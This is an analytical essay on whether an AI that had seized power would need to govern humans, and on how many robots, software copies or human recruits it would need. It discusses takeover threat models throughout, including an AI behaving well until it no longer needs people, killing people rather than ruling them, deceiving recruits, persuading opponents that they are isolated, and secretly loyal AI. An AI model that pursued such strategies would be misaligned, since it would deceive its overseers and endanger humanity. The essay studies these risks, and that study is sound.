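No army or police force is known to have policed a population with uncrewed machines alone. The nearest examples come from places where most people accept the police. In Chula Vista, California, the police have sent drones to emergency calls since 2018. By the department's own figures, the drone made it unnecessary to send a patrol car in roughly a fifth of cases. It did so by showing that there was nothing for an officer to do, and officers still went to the other calls.

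Russia has one of the largest drone forces in the world and occupies about a fifth of Ukraine. It governs that territory through its security service and national guard, officials and police brought from Russia, and Ukrainians who agreed or were forced to work for it. The UN human rights office has documented detentions, torture, and pressure on teachers and local officials to cooperate. Drones have not replaced the people who do this work, although Russia has fewer people to spare for occupied towns partly because it keeps soldiers at the front.

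Software has gone further in administration than in policing. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Chinese cities gave each resident a phone code that turned green, yellow or red, and people without a green code could not enter a shop or board a train. The software made decisions that would otherwise have needed many clerks, but people still enforced them. In February 2020 the government said that almost four million community workers, about one for every 350 residents, were staffing gates, checking temperatures and delivering food. When Shanghai shut down in 2022, drones and robot dogs broadcast instructions to stay indoors, but other provinces had to send about 38,000 medical workers to test and treat the city's 25 million people.

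Those residents mostly complied, and many supported the measures at first. In Henan province, officials used the same system against people with a grievance. Several rural banks had frozen their customers' savings in spring 2022, and depositors planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. That June officials turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, which stopped many from travelling. After a public outcry the authorities punished the officials responsible. On 10 July about a thousand depositors gathered outside a branch of the central bank in Zhengzhou, and men in white shirts dragged them away.

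## The argument that a misaligned AI would never need to govern humans

The officials in Zhengzhou used machines because they wanted something from the depositors, who were to stay at home and stop complaining. A misaligned AI that had seized power might want nothing from people at all. It would then make no difference how many police officers a camera or a drone can replace. The argument for this conclusion has four premises:

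1. A conqueror has to control a population only if it needs the people's work, faces a threat from them, or wants to rule them for its own sake.
2. A sufficiently capable AI could do all the work it needed without people.
3. People left to themselves would pose little threat to such an AI.
4. Ruling people would not be among its goals.

Therefore such an AI would have no reason to govern humans, and the shortage of manpower that has defeated human conquerors would not limit it.

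The conclusion applies only after the AI has won. It does not imply that an AI could win, or that people would survive if it did. Human history supports the premise about what makes control necessary. For example, the colonists in Tasmania did not depend on Aboriginal labour and never had to run an Aboriginal society. The other three premises are about machines that do not exist yet, so they rest more on reasoning than on evidence.

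### What could happen instead of rule

An AI that did not govern people would still affect them. Five outcomes are possible, and they differ in how much control they require.

| Outcome | What happens to people | Control it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | They live on whatever the AI does not use, with no influence over it | None |
| Confinement | They may live only in certain places | Guarding a boundary, and perhaps bringing in supplies |
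| Displacement | They lose land, water or energy that the AI uses | Clearing the land and keeping people off it |
| Killing | Some or all of them die, on purpose or as a side effect | None once they are dead |
| Trade | They exchange work or resources for things the AI makes | Enforcing agreements |

One category can turn into another. Displaced people need somewhere to go, and if the AI keeps taking land, they end up confined or dead. Confinement is the closest to government, because confined people may depend on their guards for food.

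Neglect could also happen without a conquest. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that powerful actors who no longer need people's labour will stop investing in them, as governments that live on oil or minerals often do now. "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes a broader case. According to its abstract, reproduced in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, people could lose their influence because machines compete with them in almost every role, even if no AI ever plans to seize power. In a statement published as Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, one of the paper's co-authors says that humanity's complete disempowerment and extinction, by a quick or a gradual route, "could be more likely than not". On the gradual route, police forces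 and tax offices would presumably keep running with machines as staff, so people might still be governed after losing their influence.

The best-known forecast that AI would kill humanity is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to kill everyone if people build it with anything like present methods. On the book's website, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they write that rushing to build it would mean "slaughtering countless people who are alive today". Researchers at the AI company Anthropic also warned publicly in September 2026 that AI might destroy humanity within a decade, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

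### Power over people and power to act

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales asks whether humans would lose power if AI systems sought and gained a great deal of it and did not care about human flourishing.

Bales distinguishes power over people, which is the ability to make them do things they otherwise would not, from power to act, which is the capacity to do a wide range of things. Money, technology and energy all increase power to act. If one party has illegitimate power over another, the other is by definition worse off. But someone can gain power to act without harming others. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients gain too.

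Many arguments about AI takeover start from the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI would seek it whatever its goal was. "Power" here means power to act. Humans automatically lose only when someone gains power over them, so an argument that moves straight from an AI's power to human disempowerment uses the word in two senses. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, connects the two senses with a separate premise, that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals. Bales's distinction shows how much depends on that premise. It also clarifies the argument that an AI would never need to govern humans, since an AI could have enormous power to act without exercising any power over people.

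Human disempowerment, in Bales's account, can take three forms:

- Domination is illegitimate power over people. Legitimate power does not count, as when a basketball coach directs a team with its consent and for its benefit.
- Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life, for example because people cannot get food or shelter.
- Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the direction of civilisation.

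Governing people against their interests is domination. Some philosophers would say that an AI able to control people dominates them even if it never uses that ability. Bales thinks this kind of domination would very plausibly follow from his assumptions, so he focuses on whether an AI would actually control people.

He finds two reasons why a misaligned AI might need to govern humans. It could put them to work for its goals, and it could stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. Neither would require harsh rule over everybody. An AI with money could hire workers, and to prevent threats it might only have to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, much as governments do now.

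How harsh the rule would be depends on what Bales calls the scope of the AI's goals. A stock-trading system that aims to advise on one trade within the next minute has almost no use for power over anyone. If it aims to make as much money as possible, forever and by any means, it might extract as much work as it could from people and suppress even slight interference. Bales considers it an open question whether AI systems will develop such broad goals.

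People could also lose power without being governed. An AI seeking unlimited resources might take the land and energy that people need, incapacitating them without ever giving them an order. Bales quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 line about an AI that neither loves nor hates people but has other uses for their atoms. Disenfranchisement could be much milder. Humans might keep most of the Earth and live well on it but have no say in the rest of the galaxy, which AI systems would control.

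Bales ends with ten claims that the case for disempowerment draws on. Four are about AI systems' goals, including whether they will be broad. Three are about how AI would gain power, including whether people will hand it over voluntarily. The last three are about whether power over people would be worth having, whether force would beat cooperation, and whether AI would gain its power in ways that deprive others. He thinks the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if the assumptions of writers such as Yudkowsky are right, but he considers the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative.

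### The Goldilocks zone

The claim most relevant to government is that controlling people would be both possible and worthwhile for an AI only in a middle range of capability, which Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. An AI below this range is too weak to control people. An AI above it can do any task better than people can and has little to fear from them, so it gains little by controlling them.

If AI improves gradually, it should pass through the zone at some point. But the zone may be empty, because any system strong enough to subdue humanity may already be strong enough to do without people. Bales does not decide between these possibilities. He adds that the AI might control people only temporarily, leaving them alone once they no longer mattered to it.

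Hypothetical figures show what the argument depends on. They are in arbitrary units per year.

| AI's capability | Value of people's work to it | Expected loss if it leaves them alone | Cost of controlling them | Net gain from control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 40 | 500 | −400 |
| Middle | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| High | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 |

Control brings a net gain only in the middle row. But if the most capable AI needed 1 unit of resources to control people instead of 5, control would bring a net gain of 2, and the AI would have a reason to govern people it barely needed. The argument therefore requires more than a low value for human labour. It also requires the resources needed for control to fall more slowly than the benefits, and nobody knows whether they would.

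This weakens the claim that an AI would never govern humans, but it does little to support the idea that manpower would limit the AI. An AI that controlled people because doing so took almost no resources would not be short of manpower. The limit matters only where people are valuable or dangerous and controlling them takes a lot of resources. In the example, this is clearest in the low row, where the AI would gain most from control but lacks the resources for it. It could also happen in the middle row, where control would no longer be worthwhile if it took more than 80 units.

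### Whether people left alone would be a threat

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect a superintelligence to leave people alone. One reason they give is that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. *Resources for Chapter 5*, a page on their book's website, lists the hope of being left alone among those the book answers.

Stopping people from building a rival AI would take much less than an occupation. An occupying army has to be in every village because guerrillas can get the rifles and food they need in any of them. The most advanced AI systems need huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, so a misaligned AI could concentrate on data centres, chip factories and power supplies. This would be more like defending an enclave than policing a country. But if better methods made it possible to build a dangerous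 system with a few ordinary computers, the AI would face the occupier's problem of finding hidden opponents among everyone else.

An AI that did feel threatened might also kill people instead of governing them. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who studies ways to control untrustworthy AI systems, suggests that an AI without complete dominance after a takeover might be more likely to keep power if it killed most people. He expects weaker AIs to have more reason to do this than stronger ones. Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay similarly found that human governments were more likely to commit mass killing when guerrillas were strong and popular. A shortage of manpower might therefore make an AI more dangerous.

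People also disagree about how easily an AI could kill everyone. In 2025 a RAND team led by Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, published a report on whether an AI could cause human extinction, leaving aside whether it would try. Vermeer summarised the report in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started from the hypothesis that no scenario would show AI to be conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. It concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible. An AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep going without people as society collapsed.

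The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply published the following month, objects that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. It cites the 1940 bombing of Rotterdam, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, roughly one in 8,000, before the country surrendered. It argues that once an AI had control, it could cause human extinction by any means and at any time it chose.

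The reply is right that winning takes far less than killing everyone. But it assumes that surrender brings control, and occupiers have often found that it did not. Iraq's army collapsed within weeks in 2003, and an insurgency followed. The Dutch also surrendered to a conqueror they expected to govern them, and Dutch officials kept working. People who believed that surrender meant death would have less reason to give up. To carry out its plans at leisure, an AI would have to keep people from resisting in the meantime, so the argument assumes that the AI has already solved the problem of control.

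### Whether trade would be cheaper than force

Force is only one way to get people to work or keep them peaceful. Bales points out that nations often trade for what they could try to seize, because war is costly and even strong countries sometimes lose. People attacked by an AI would probably fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled, which would reduce the attacker's advantage even if those systems were less capable. He also mentions research suggesting that trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, since both have something to lose.

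The philosopher Will MacAskill wants to make bargaining more attractive to AI systems. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, he proposes training them to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and creating institutions that let humans and AIs make contracts both sides trust. Risk aversion would make an AI less likely to rebel, because rebellion might fail. A system indifferent to risk would give up a guaranteed 1 per cent of the world's resources for a 2 per cent chance of getting all of them, while a strongly risk-averse system would keep the 1 per cent. But the proposal depends on training that works, and a misaligned AI is by definition one whose training did not produce the goals its developers intended.

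A common reply is that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) thinks this is a poor comparison. Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning hard-to-reach places. The main obstacle is that nobody can explain a deal to an ant, whereas an AI could explain one to us.

Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) that being able to talk to a superintelligence would not be enough to make it spare the Earth. If it surrounded the Sun with collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's energy. He compares this with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for 77 dollars out of a fortune of 170 billion. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but he still wouldn't hand over the money. Nor would he pay 77 dollars for a biscuit, because he can buy biscuits more cheaply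 elsewhere.

Those who expect trade often appeal to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which holds that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two invented countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each batch. Working alone, Freedonia spends 26 hours making 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Sylvania spends 50. If they trade, Freedonia can make 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, and Sylvania can make 45 hot dogs and swap 15 of them for 30 buns. Each country still ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

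The law of comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and it assumes that both countries continue to exist. Freedonia saves one hour by trading. If it could take Sylvania's farms and run them with its own machines, it would weigh that hour against everything the farms could produce. Trade can therefore protect people only while seizing what they have takes more resources than it yields. The law also does not guarantee that the share of the gains going to Sylvania's workers will be enough to feed them.

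Property law might raise that cost. An AI that could grow rich lawfully would have reason to preserve the laws that protect its wealth from other AIs, and the same laws might protect people. This argument holds only if there are several AIs of comparable strength, none of which can ignore the others, and if they prefer laws that cover humans to laws that cover only themselves. European states that respected each other's property did not usually respect the property of the peoples they colonised.

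Rival AIs could also make things worse. Bales thinks humans might ally with some AIs against others. But Greenblatt notes that AIs in an industrial race might be unable to agree to slow down for people's sake, and that several takeover attempts could kill many people even if they all failed. An AI with human allies might also have to protect them from its competitors, as American soldiers had to defend the Sunni tribes in Iraq before the tribes' help was useful.

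### Whether an AI would spare people it did not need

If an AI needed nothing from people and could not be threatened by them, their survival would depend on whether it had any motive to spare them. Greenblatt accepts that an AI that held all power and was indifferent to people would probably kill them as a by-product of expanding its industry. But he thinks even a very weak motive could save them, because keeping them alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach.

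He puts the chance that the AI would have at least a weak motive to spare people at about 85 per cent. It might care slightly about them as a result of its training, or expect other powerful beings, such as aliens, to reward it for sparing them. He sees about a 20 per cent chance that a weak motive would not be enough, for example because the AI was impatient or locked in a race. Together, these estimates imply a 68 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that the AI would have a sufficient motive to spare people. After small adjustments, he estimates a 25 per cent chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity and a 15 per cent chance that it would kill everyone.

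Greenblatt adds about 4 percentage points of extinction risk for AIs that actively want to harm people and about 5 for killing during the takeover itself, for a total of roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, so the expected death toll is about half of everyone alive. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and the figures are guesses. They are mainly useful for showing where he and others disagree. One reader, replying to him, agreed with much of the reasoning but put the chance that an AI cared even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Replacing Greenblatt's 85 per cent with 15 lowers the chance that a weak motive exists and is enough from 68 per cent to 12.

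The survivors in Greenblatt's scenarios might need more governing than the argument allows for. He points out that an AI with only a weak motive to keep people alive might wreck the Earth's environment and keep them in a shelter. They would depend on the AI for food and air. Somebody would have to distribute supplies, repair the shelter and stop the inhabitants from damaging it, which is a form of government even if its only purpose is to keep them alive. It would also take little effort to enforce. Liberman observed that ration cards helped occupiers control factory workers, and people in a shelter could not even go to a farm for food.

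A similar life could be comfortable. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers a future in which humanity survives but never regains control, and reasons that a superintelligence that chose to keep people could provide for them as well as the resources it allotted allowed. In Bales's terms, they would be disenfranchised but not incapacitated.

An AI might also want to rule people because its goals involve them directly. Developers train AI systems largely on human writing and judgements, so a misaligned system might want some distorted version of human approval. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to have strong preferences about living people, because if it reflected on its goals it would probably settle on something less specific. If he is wrong, an AI could have a lasting reason to control people, no matter how capable it became.

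### How long an AI would need human work

Most of the dispute over governing depends on the premise that an AI could do its own work, which Bales, Greenblatt, and Yudkowsky and Soares would all accept for a capable enough system. It is uncertain whether an AI would reach that level before it seized power or only some time afterwards. The other objections also depend on this timing, because while an AI relies on people, they can hurt it by refusing to work and it can gain by paying them.

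Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, defines a self-sufficient AI in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* as a set of AI systems, joined to factories, mines, chip plants and robots, that can keep increasing its own numbers without any mental or physical work by humans. It could maintain and repair itself even if a plague killed everyone. This is much harder than outperforming people at desk work. The armed robot that held a position in Ukraine for six weeks needed its crew about every two days, and no chip factory runs without technicians.

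An AI that understood its dependence on people might behave well until they had built enough robots for it to do without them. It would then never have to rule a population it needed. This is the best reason to think the Goldilocks zone is empty. But while the AI waited, its developers might discover its goals, retrain it or replace it with a newer system, or a rival might act first. An AI that expected to lose its chance might move early, while it still needed people to keep the power stations running.

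The RAND team listed the ability to operate without humans as one of its conditions for extinction, so an AI that acted before it had this ability would have good reason to keep at least some people alive. Greenblatt also suggests that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies through a transitional period. It is less clear whether the AI would have to govern the people it spared by force, since it might pay them, deceive them about whom they were working for, or rely on a human government that had sided with it.

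It would also be hard to force people to do some kinds of work. *Living with AGI* proposes that an AI might keep people content and obedient so that they could solve problems in emergencies it could not handle itself. A commenter objects that complete control could destroy the independent thinking that made them useful.

Force might be enough to get routine work done, and an AI could need to control far fewer people than all of humanity. Suppose it needed 10 million workers to run mines, power stations and chip plants until its robots could replace them. With their families they might come to 30 million people, and under the rule of 20 guards per 1,000 people, the AI would need 600,000 guards. But those workers would also need farmers, doctors, lorry drivers and teachers, who would have families of their own. An AI that took power too early could depend on most of an economy and have to keep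 order among hundreds of millions of people.

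## Whether an AI that had to control people would lack the manpower

An AI that seized power while it still needed or feared people would have to control them, possibly across the whole world. Under the rule of 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, controlling the world's roughly 8.25 billion people would take about 165 million personnel. The world's armed forces have somewhat more than 20 million soldiers on active duty.

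A human army that size could not rotate, because keeping 165 million people in the field with six-month tours and 18-month breaks would take 660 million in uniform, or about one adult in nine. Robots don't need time at home, so an AI could leave each machine in place and keep only enough spares to cover breakdowns. A robot could also work longer hours than a person. Even if it spent half its time charging or under repair, it would be on duty for 84 hours a week, as long as two people working 42 hours each.

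Some of the work, such as that of clerks, analysts and interpreters, can be done at a desk and doesn't require a body. The table assumes that software takes over a third of the jobs and that each robot replaces two people in the rest. Both figures are guesses meant only to illustrate how the requirement shrinks.

| Basis for the density | Per 1,000 | People needed worldwide | After software takes a third | Robots needed |
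|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goode's minimum, for a mild insurgency | 2.8 | 23 million | 15 million | 8 million |
| McGrath's average | 13.26 | 109 million | 73 million | 36 million |
| The planning rule | 20 | 165 million | 110 million | 55 million |
| France in Algeria, 1960 | 54 | 446 million | 297 million | 149 million |

These totals are for an AI that holds every country at once. It could instead take one region at a time, as Challe did in Algeria, and leave quiet places alone. It would have no home country to draw troops from, though its opponents also couldn't shelter in a neighbouring state.

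### Copies of software

The best-known argument that an AI would have enough workers is that it could be copied many times. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy imagined an AI that could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. He assumed, following an earlier report, that training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Whoever had trained it could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times as many as work for Intel or Google.

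If training takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and one copy working at human speed uses 10^14 a second, the computation used in training could run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years. The same computation could run about 320 million copies for one year. Karnofsky concluded that hostile AIs with human-like skills and a population close to humanity's would be "a civilization-level problem", even if no single copy was cleverer than a person.

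Karnofsky was describing a hypothetical system, and newer estimates range from far below his to far above it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, estimates that a leading company could run 1 to 10 billion copies of its AI by 2030. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as an employee, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. This assumes that AI systems will by then need no more computing power than a human brain. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects the computers projected for about 2027 to run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds that the physical world may limit that speed.

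Even Amodei's lower number would cover the desk work. A third of 165 million is 55 million jobs, and six million copies working ten times as fast as people could do them. But ten billion copies would leave the other 110 million jobs, which need a physical presence, such as guarding a gate or going on patrol. Once software does all the desk jobs, more copies help only if they make each body in the physical jobs more useful.

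They might do that by supplying information. East Germany's secret police had about 17 employees and informers per 1,000 people, and the same density worldwide would take 140 million watchers. That many copies of an AI could read messages, listen to calls and compare what they heard in every language. An army that knew whom to arrest would need fewer sweeps and harm fewer bystanders. But informers also reported what neighbours said in the kitchen, and people who know their phones are monitored can leave them behind. Someone also has to make the arrests, so the police software in Xinjiang created work for thousands of officers.

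### The shortage of robots

The world has far fewer robots than copies of software. According to the International Federation of Robotics' 2026 press release *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year. The federation expects them to install 806,000 in 2029. Most industrial robots are arms that stay in one place, so they could help build an occupying force but not patrol as part of it.

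Another of the federation's releases, Notimérica's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, reports that almost 250,000 professional service robots were sold in 2025. Nearly half move goods, and many of the others guide visitors or clean floors. Consumers bought 34.2 million robots, mostly for housework. The figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true totals are probably higher. Industry can therefore already make tens of millions of simple moving machines a year.

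Humanoid robots could use doors, stairs and vehicles designed for people. The federation counted only about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots sold in 2025. TechCentral.ie's *Seven thousand humanoid robots sold worldwide in 2025* (2026) notes that this figure leaves out consumer and military models. Many of the buyers wanted the robots only to collect data for training AI.

Sales have since grown quickly, though counts differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three for the first half of 2026: 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint Research, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese manufacturers. By December, Counterpoint's total for the year had passed 38,000, according to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site. Most of the growth came from robots that deal with the public in places such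 as parks and shops, while factories and warehouses were still testing humanoid robots. The lowest requirement in the table, 8 million robots, is about 200 times Counterpoint's total.

The research firm IDC expects sales of 750,000 humanoid robots in 2030, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ (2026), and Bank of America expects 1.2 million. Even at 1.2 million a year, making 55 million would take 46 years.

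But these are forecasts of what customers will buy, and an AI that controlled the world's factories could convert them to making robots. The United States made about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, an average of doubling every year. If the world makes 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and output doubles every year, the total built will pass 8 million in 2033, 55 million in 2035 and 165 million in 2037. If output quadruples every year, as it roughly did in the first half of 2026, the total will pass 55 million in 2031. Growth that fast seldom lasts once an industry is large.

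Precision parts, such as small motors, gears and hands, would probably be a bigger obstacle than raw materials or money, because the factories that make them are small and take time to expand. At 70 kilograms each, 55 million humanoids would weigh about as much as 2.6 million cars, and the world makes that many vehicles in less than two weeks. IDC puts the average price at 29,600 dollars, down from 37,000. At that price, 55 million would cost 1.6 trillion dollars, compared with the about 2.7 trillion that governments spent on their armed forces in 2024.

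Today's humanoids also cannot do the job. The federation says most current uses are specialised and the robots often need a person to control them remotely. A remotely controlled robot keeps the guard out of danger but saves little labour. Robots also need maintenance. If one technician could look after 20 robots, a force of 55 million would need 2.75 million technicians. The AI would depend on their obedience, as a tyrant depends on his guards, unless the robots could repair one another.

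Robots that could search a house, question a driver and calm a crowd could probably also do much of the work the AI needed from people. The AI would therefore be shortest of manpower before it had such robots, which is also when it would most need human workers.

### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

An AI might not have to build the machines itself, because governments and companies may build them first. Davidson and colleagues mainly worry about people using such machines to seize power. They argue that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. AI systems that could do all these jobs and obeyed one person would end that reliance. Strikes would lose much of their force because machines could replace the strikers. The ruler could later replace the allies who had helped in the coup.

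One person could gain control of an automated army in several ways. A head of state might insist that military robots obey his orders, or a company executive might train AI systems to be secretly loyal to him. Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else could take over robots that others had deployed. Most of the army does not have to take part, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other forces from intervening.

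A few battalions are enough for a coup because the rest of the state usually keeps working for whoever wins. They would not be enough to control a population that refused to accept the result. But if the state's police, tax officials and clerks were already machines, the winner would gain control of them too, which could help a misaligned AI get around the shortage of robots. Davidson and colleagues warn that if people staged a coup using AI systems that nobody had noticed were misaligned, those systems might later take power for themselves.

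The argument depends on capabilities well beyond those of 2025, when they wrote it, and on armies widely deploying fully autonomous weapons. They concede that full automation won't happen overnight, but they expect military competition to push governments towards it. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs 18 dollars an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below one dollar. Running humanoids for the hours that 165 million people would work on 42-hour weeks would then cost less than 400 billion dollars a year, instead of about 6.5 trillion.

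Events in South Korea in December 2024 illustrate how soldiers can refuse orders, a check that automation would remove. On the night of 3 December President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and soldiers and police went to the National Assembly, which had the power to end it. Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the army's special forces, testified that Yoon told him by telephone to break down the door and drag out the people inside. Kwak said he judged the order illegal and held his men back. Cho Sung-hyun, a colonel in the command that defends Seoul, testified that he was also ordered to remove lawmakers, and that he told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. Yoon denied giving such an order.

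Shortly after one in the morning, all 190 Assembly members present, out of 300, voted to lift martial law, and Yoon complied before dawn. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April, it attributed the quick vote to citizens who had resisted and to soldiers and police who had carried out their duties half-heartedly. The commanders' refusals came only after they had sent troops to the Assembly, where some soldiers broke windows to get in. Staff who piled furniture against the doors gave the lawmakers time to vote.

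Robots that obeyed the president could have cleared the chamber before the vote, while robots built to refuse illegal orders might have been more dependable than Kwak's soldiers and never entered the building. Davidson and colleagues want military AI to be able to refuse illegal orders, but they expect people to be reluctant to trust machines to judge which orders are illegal. A rule that robots must refuse such orders would not protect anyone from an AI that controlled the robots and did not accept the rule.

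Copies of one AI might also all behave alike. Hume's tyrant depended on what his guards expected of one another, and human guards usually waver a few at a time, which gives the ruler some warning. Guards who are copies of the same AI would probably all obey or all refuse. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that if up to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three best AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

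### Losing influence without a seizure of power

Governments and companies could also hand the same jobs to AI without any coup. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As machines take over these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want, even if the laws stay the same. Changes in one area speed up changes in others, for example when companies that earn their money from AI lobby for laws that favour it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in catastrophe without any single breakthrough in AI.

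On this path, most people would keep obeying familiar laws out of habit, so the force needed would be closer to ordinary policing than to an army of 165 million. At 3 police per 1,000 people, about the American level in the early 1990s if civilian employees are included, the whole world would need 25 million. Governments may already employ that many. Machines could replace these police as they retired, so by the time people wanted their influence back, there would be no human force left that might have sided with them.

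*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, observes that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. Software and robotics may also advance at different rates. If robots learned to clean floors but not to question a suspect, governments would keep their human police, who could still refuse orders. People would then lose influence over the economy sooner than over the use of force.

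### Human helpers

An AI that was short of robots could recruit people. British India shows how few soldiers a foreign ruler can need when enough local people work for it. Around 1900, about 75,000 British and 150,000 Indian soldiers held a territory of 294 million people, less than one soldier per 1,000 inhabitants, not counting the police. Indian princes, landowners and officials did most of the daily governing. At that density, 6.3 million soldiers could hold the whole world, and a ruler that supplied a third of them, as Britain did, would need only 2.1 million of its own.

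In 1857, when Indian soldiers in British India outnumbered European ones by more than five to one, much of the Bengal army mutinied. Afterwards, Britain kept about one British soldier there for every two Indian ones. An AI's human recruits could also mutiny or refuse orders, so it would have to keep enough machines to deter them.

Pay would not be the main difficulty. Local people made up two-thirds of the forces in Malaya and Iraq. If people made up the same share of a force of 165 million, the AI would have to hire 110 million. At the 300 dollars a month that the Americans paid the Sons of Iraq, their wages would come to about 400 billion dollars a year. Some recruits might not know they were working for an AI, since police officers who get orders from their usual ministry can't easily tell who wrote them. Others might join out of fear of their neighbours, as some Sunni tribes sided with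 the Americans partly because they feared the Mahdi Army. An AI could also exploit such fears between countries by arming one against another.

Recruits might also be hard to keep. In selectorate theory, supporters stay loyal to protect their privileges, but an AI that was building robots would need its human helpers less each year, and they could see this. Davidson and colleagues predict that a ruler could replace even his closest allies with machines. Allies who expected this would have a reason to desert early. The AI could promise to keep them, but that promise would be at least as hard to believe as an occupier's promise to leave.

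### Persuasion in place of force

People who believe in a ruler need less guarding, so an AI that could change what people believe might need a much smaller force. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) used questionnaires to measure the political opinions of about 77,000 people in Britain. A conversation with an AI changed those opinions more than a static written message did.

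An AI would have enough copies to talk to everybody. If each of 8.25 billion people talked with it for ten minutes a day, about 57 million conversations would be going on at any moment, which is within Karnofsky's estimate of the number of copies. The millions of copies Amodei describes could also do this, because a copy that works ten times as fast as a person can hold several conversations at once. But about a quarter of humanity does not use the internet, so the AI could not reach them online.

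Small effects could matter a great deal before a revolt begins. In the hypothetical town of 1,000 people, persuading one of the first 20 protesters to stay at home prevented a march of 640. An AI might only have to convince its opponents that few of their neighbours agreed with them, without changing anyone's opinion of its rule. This would exploit the hidden preferences that Kuran described. Arendt thought terror kept people isolated from one another, and software that managed most of their communication might isolate them with less violence.

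The experiment differs from an occupation, however, because people who submit to a conqueror may lose their work, land or safety, while participants who changed an answer in a questionnaire lost nothing. The participants also had no reason to see the AI as an enemy. People who knew that a hostile AI was talking to them would probably discount what it told them, as occupied populations have discounted the occupier's newspapers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect also fades, with roughly two-fifths of the change in opinion remaining after a month. The methods that made the AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate, and people who caught it lying might stop listening.

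### Rival systems and the limits of the ratio

If governments or companies still controlled other AI systems, those systems could help a resistance movement hide its messages, plan attacks and make weapons. They could also hack the robots. Davidson and colleagues treat hacking as a way to seize an automated army, but a rival could also use it to take the army back. A garrison of 55 million machines in every town would give a rival many targets that run similar software. Israel's barrier around Gaza failed in 2023 because its cameras and guns relied on the same networks, and a robot garrison with one control system would share that weakness.

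An AI with rivals would have to divide its forces, because machines that hold villages must be dispersed, while machines that fight another army work best together. France found the same with its troops when it kept a small striking force separate from its garrisons. Rivalry would bring back the manpower shortage that occupiers have faced, even for an AI with plenty of robots, unless the rivals agreed to share control of people.

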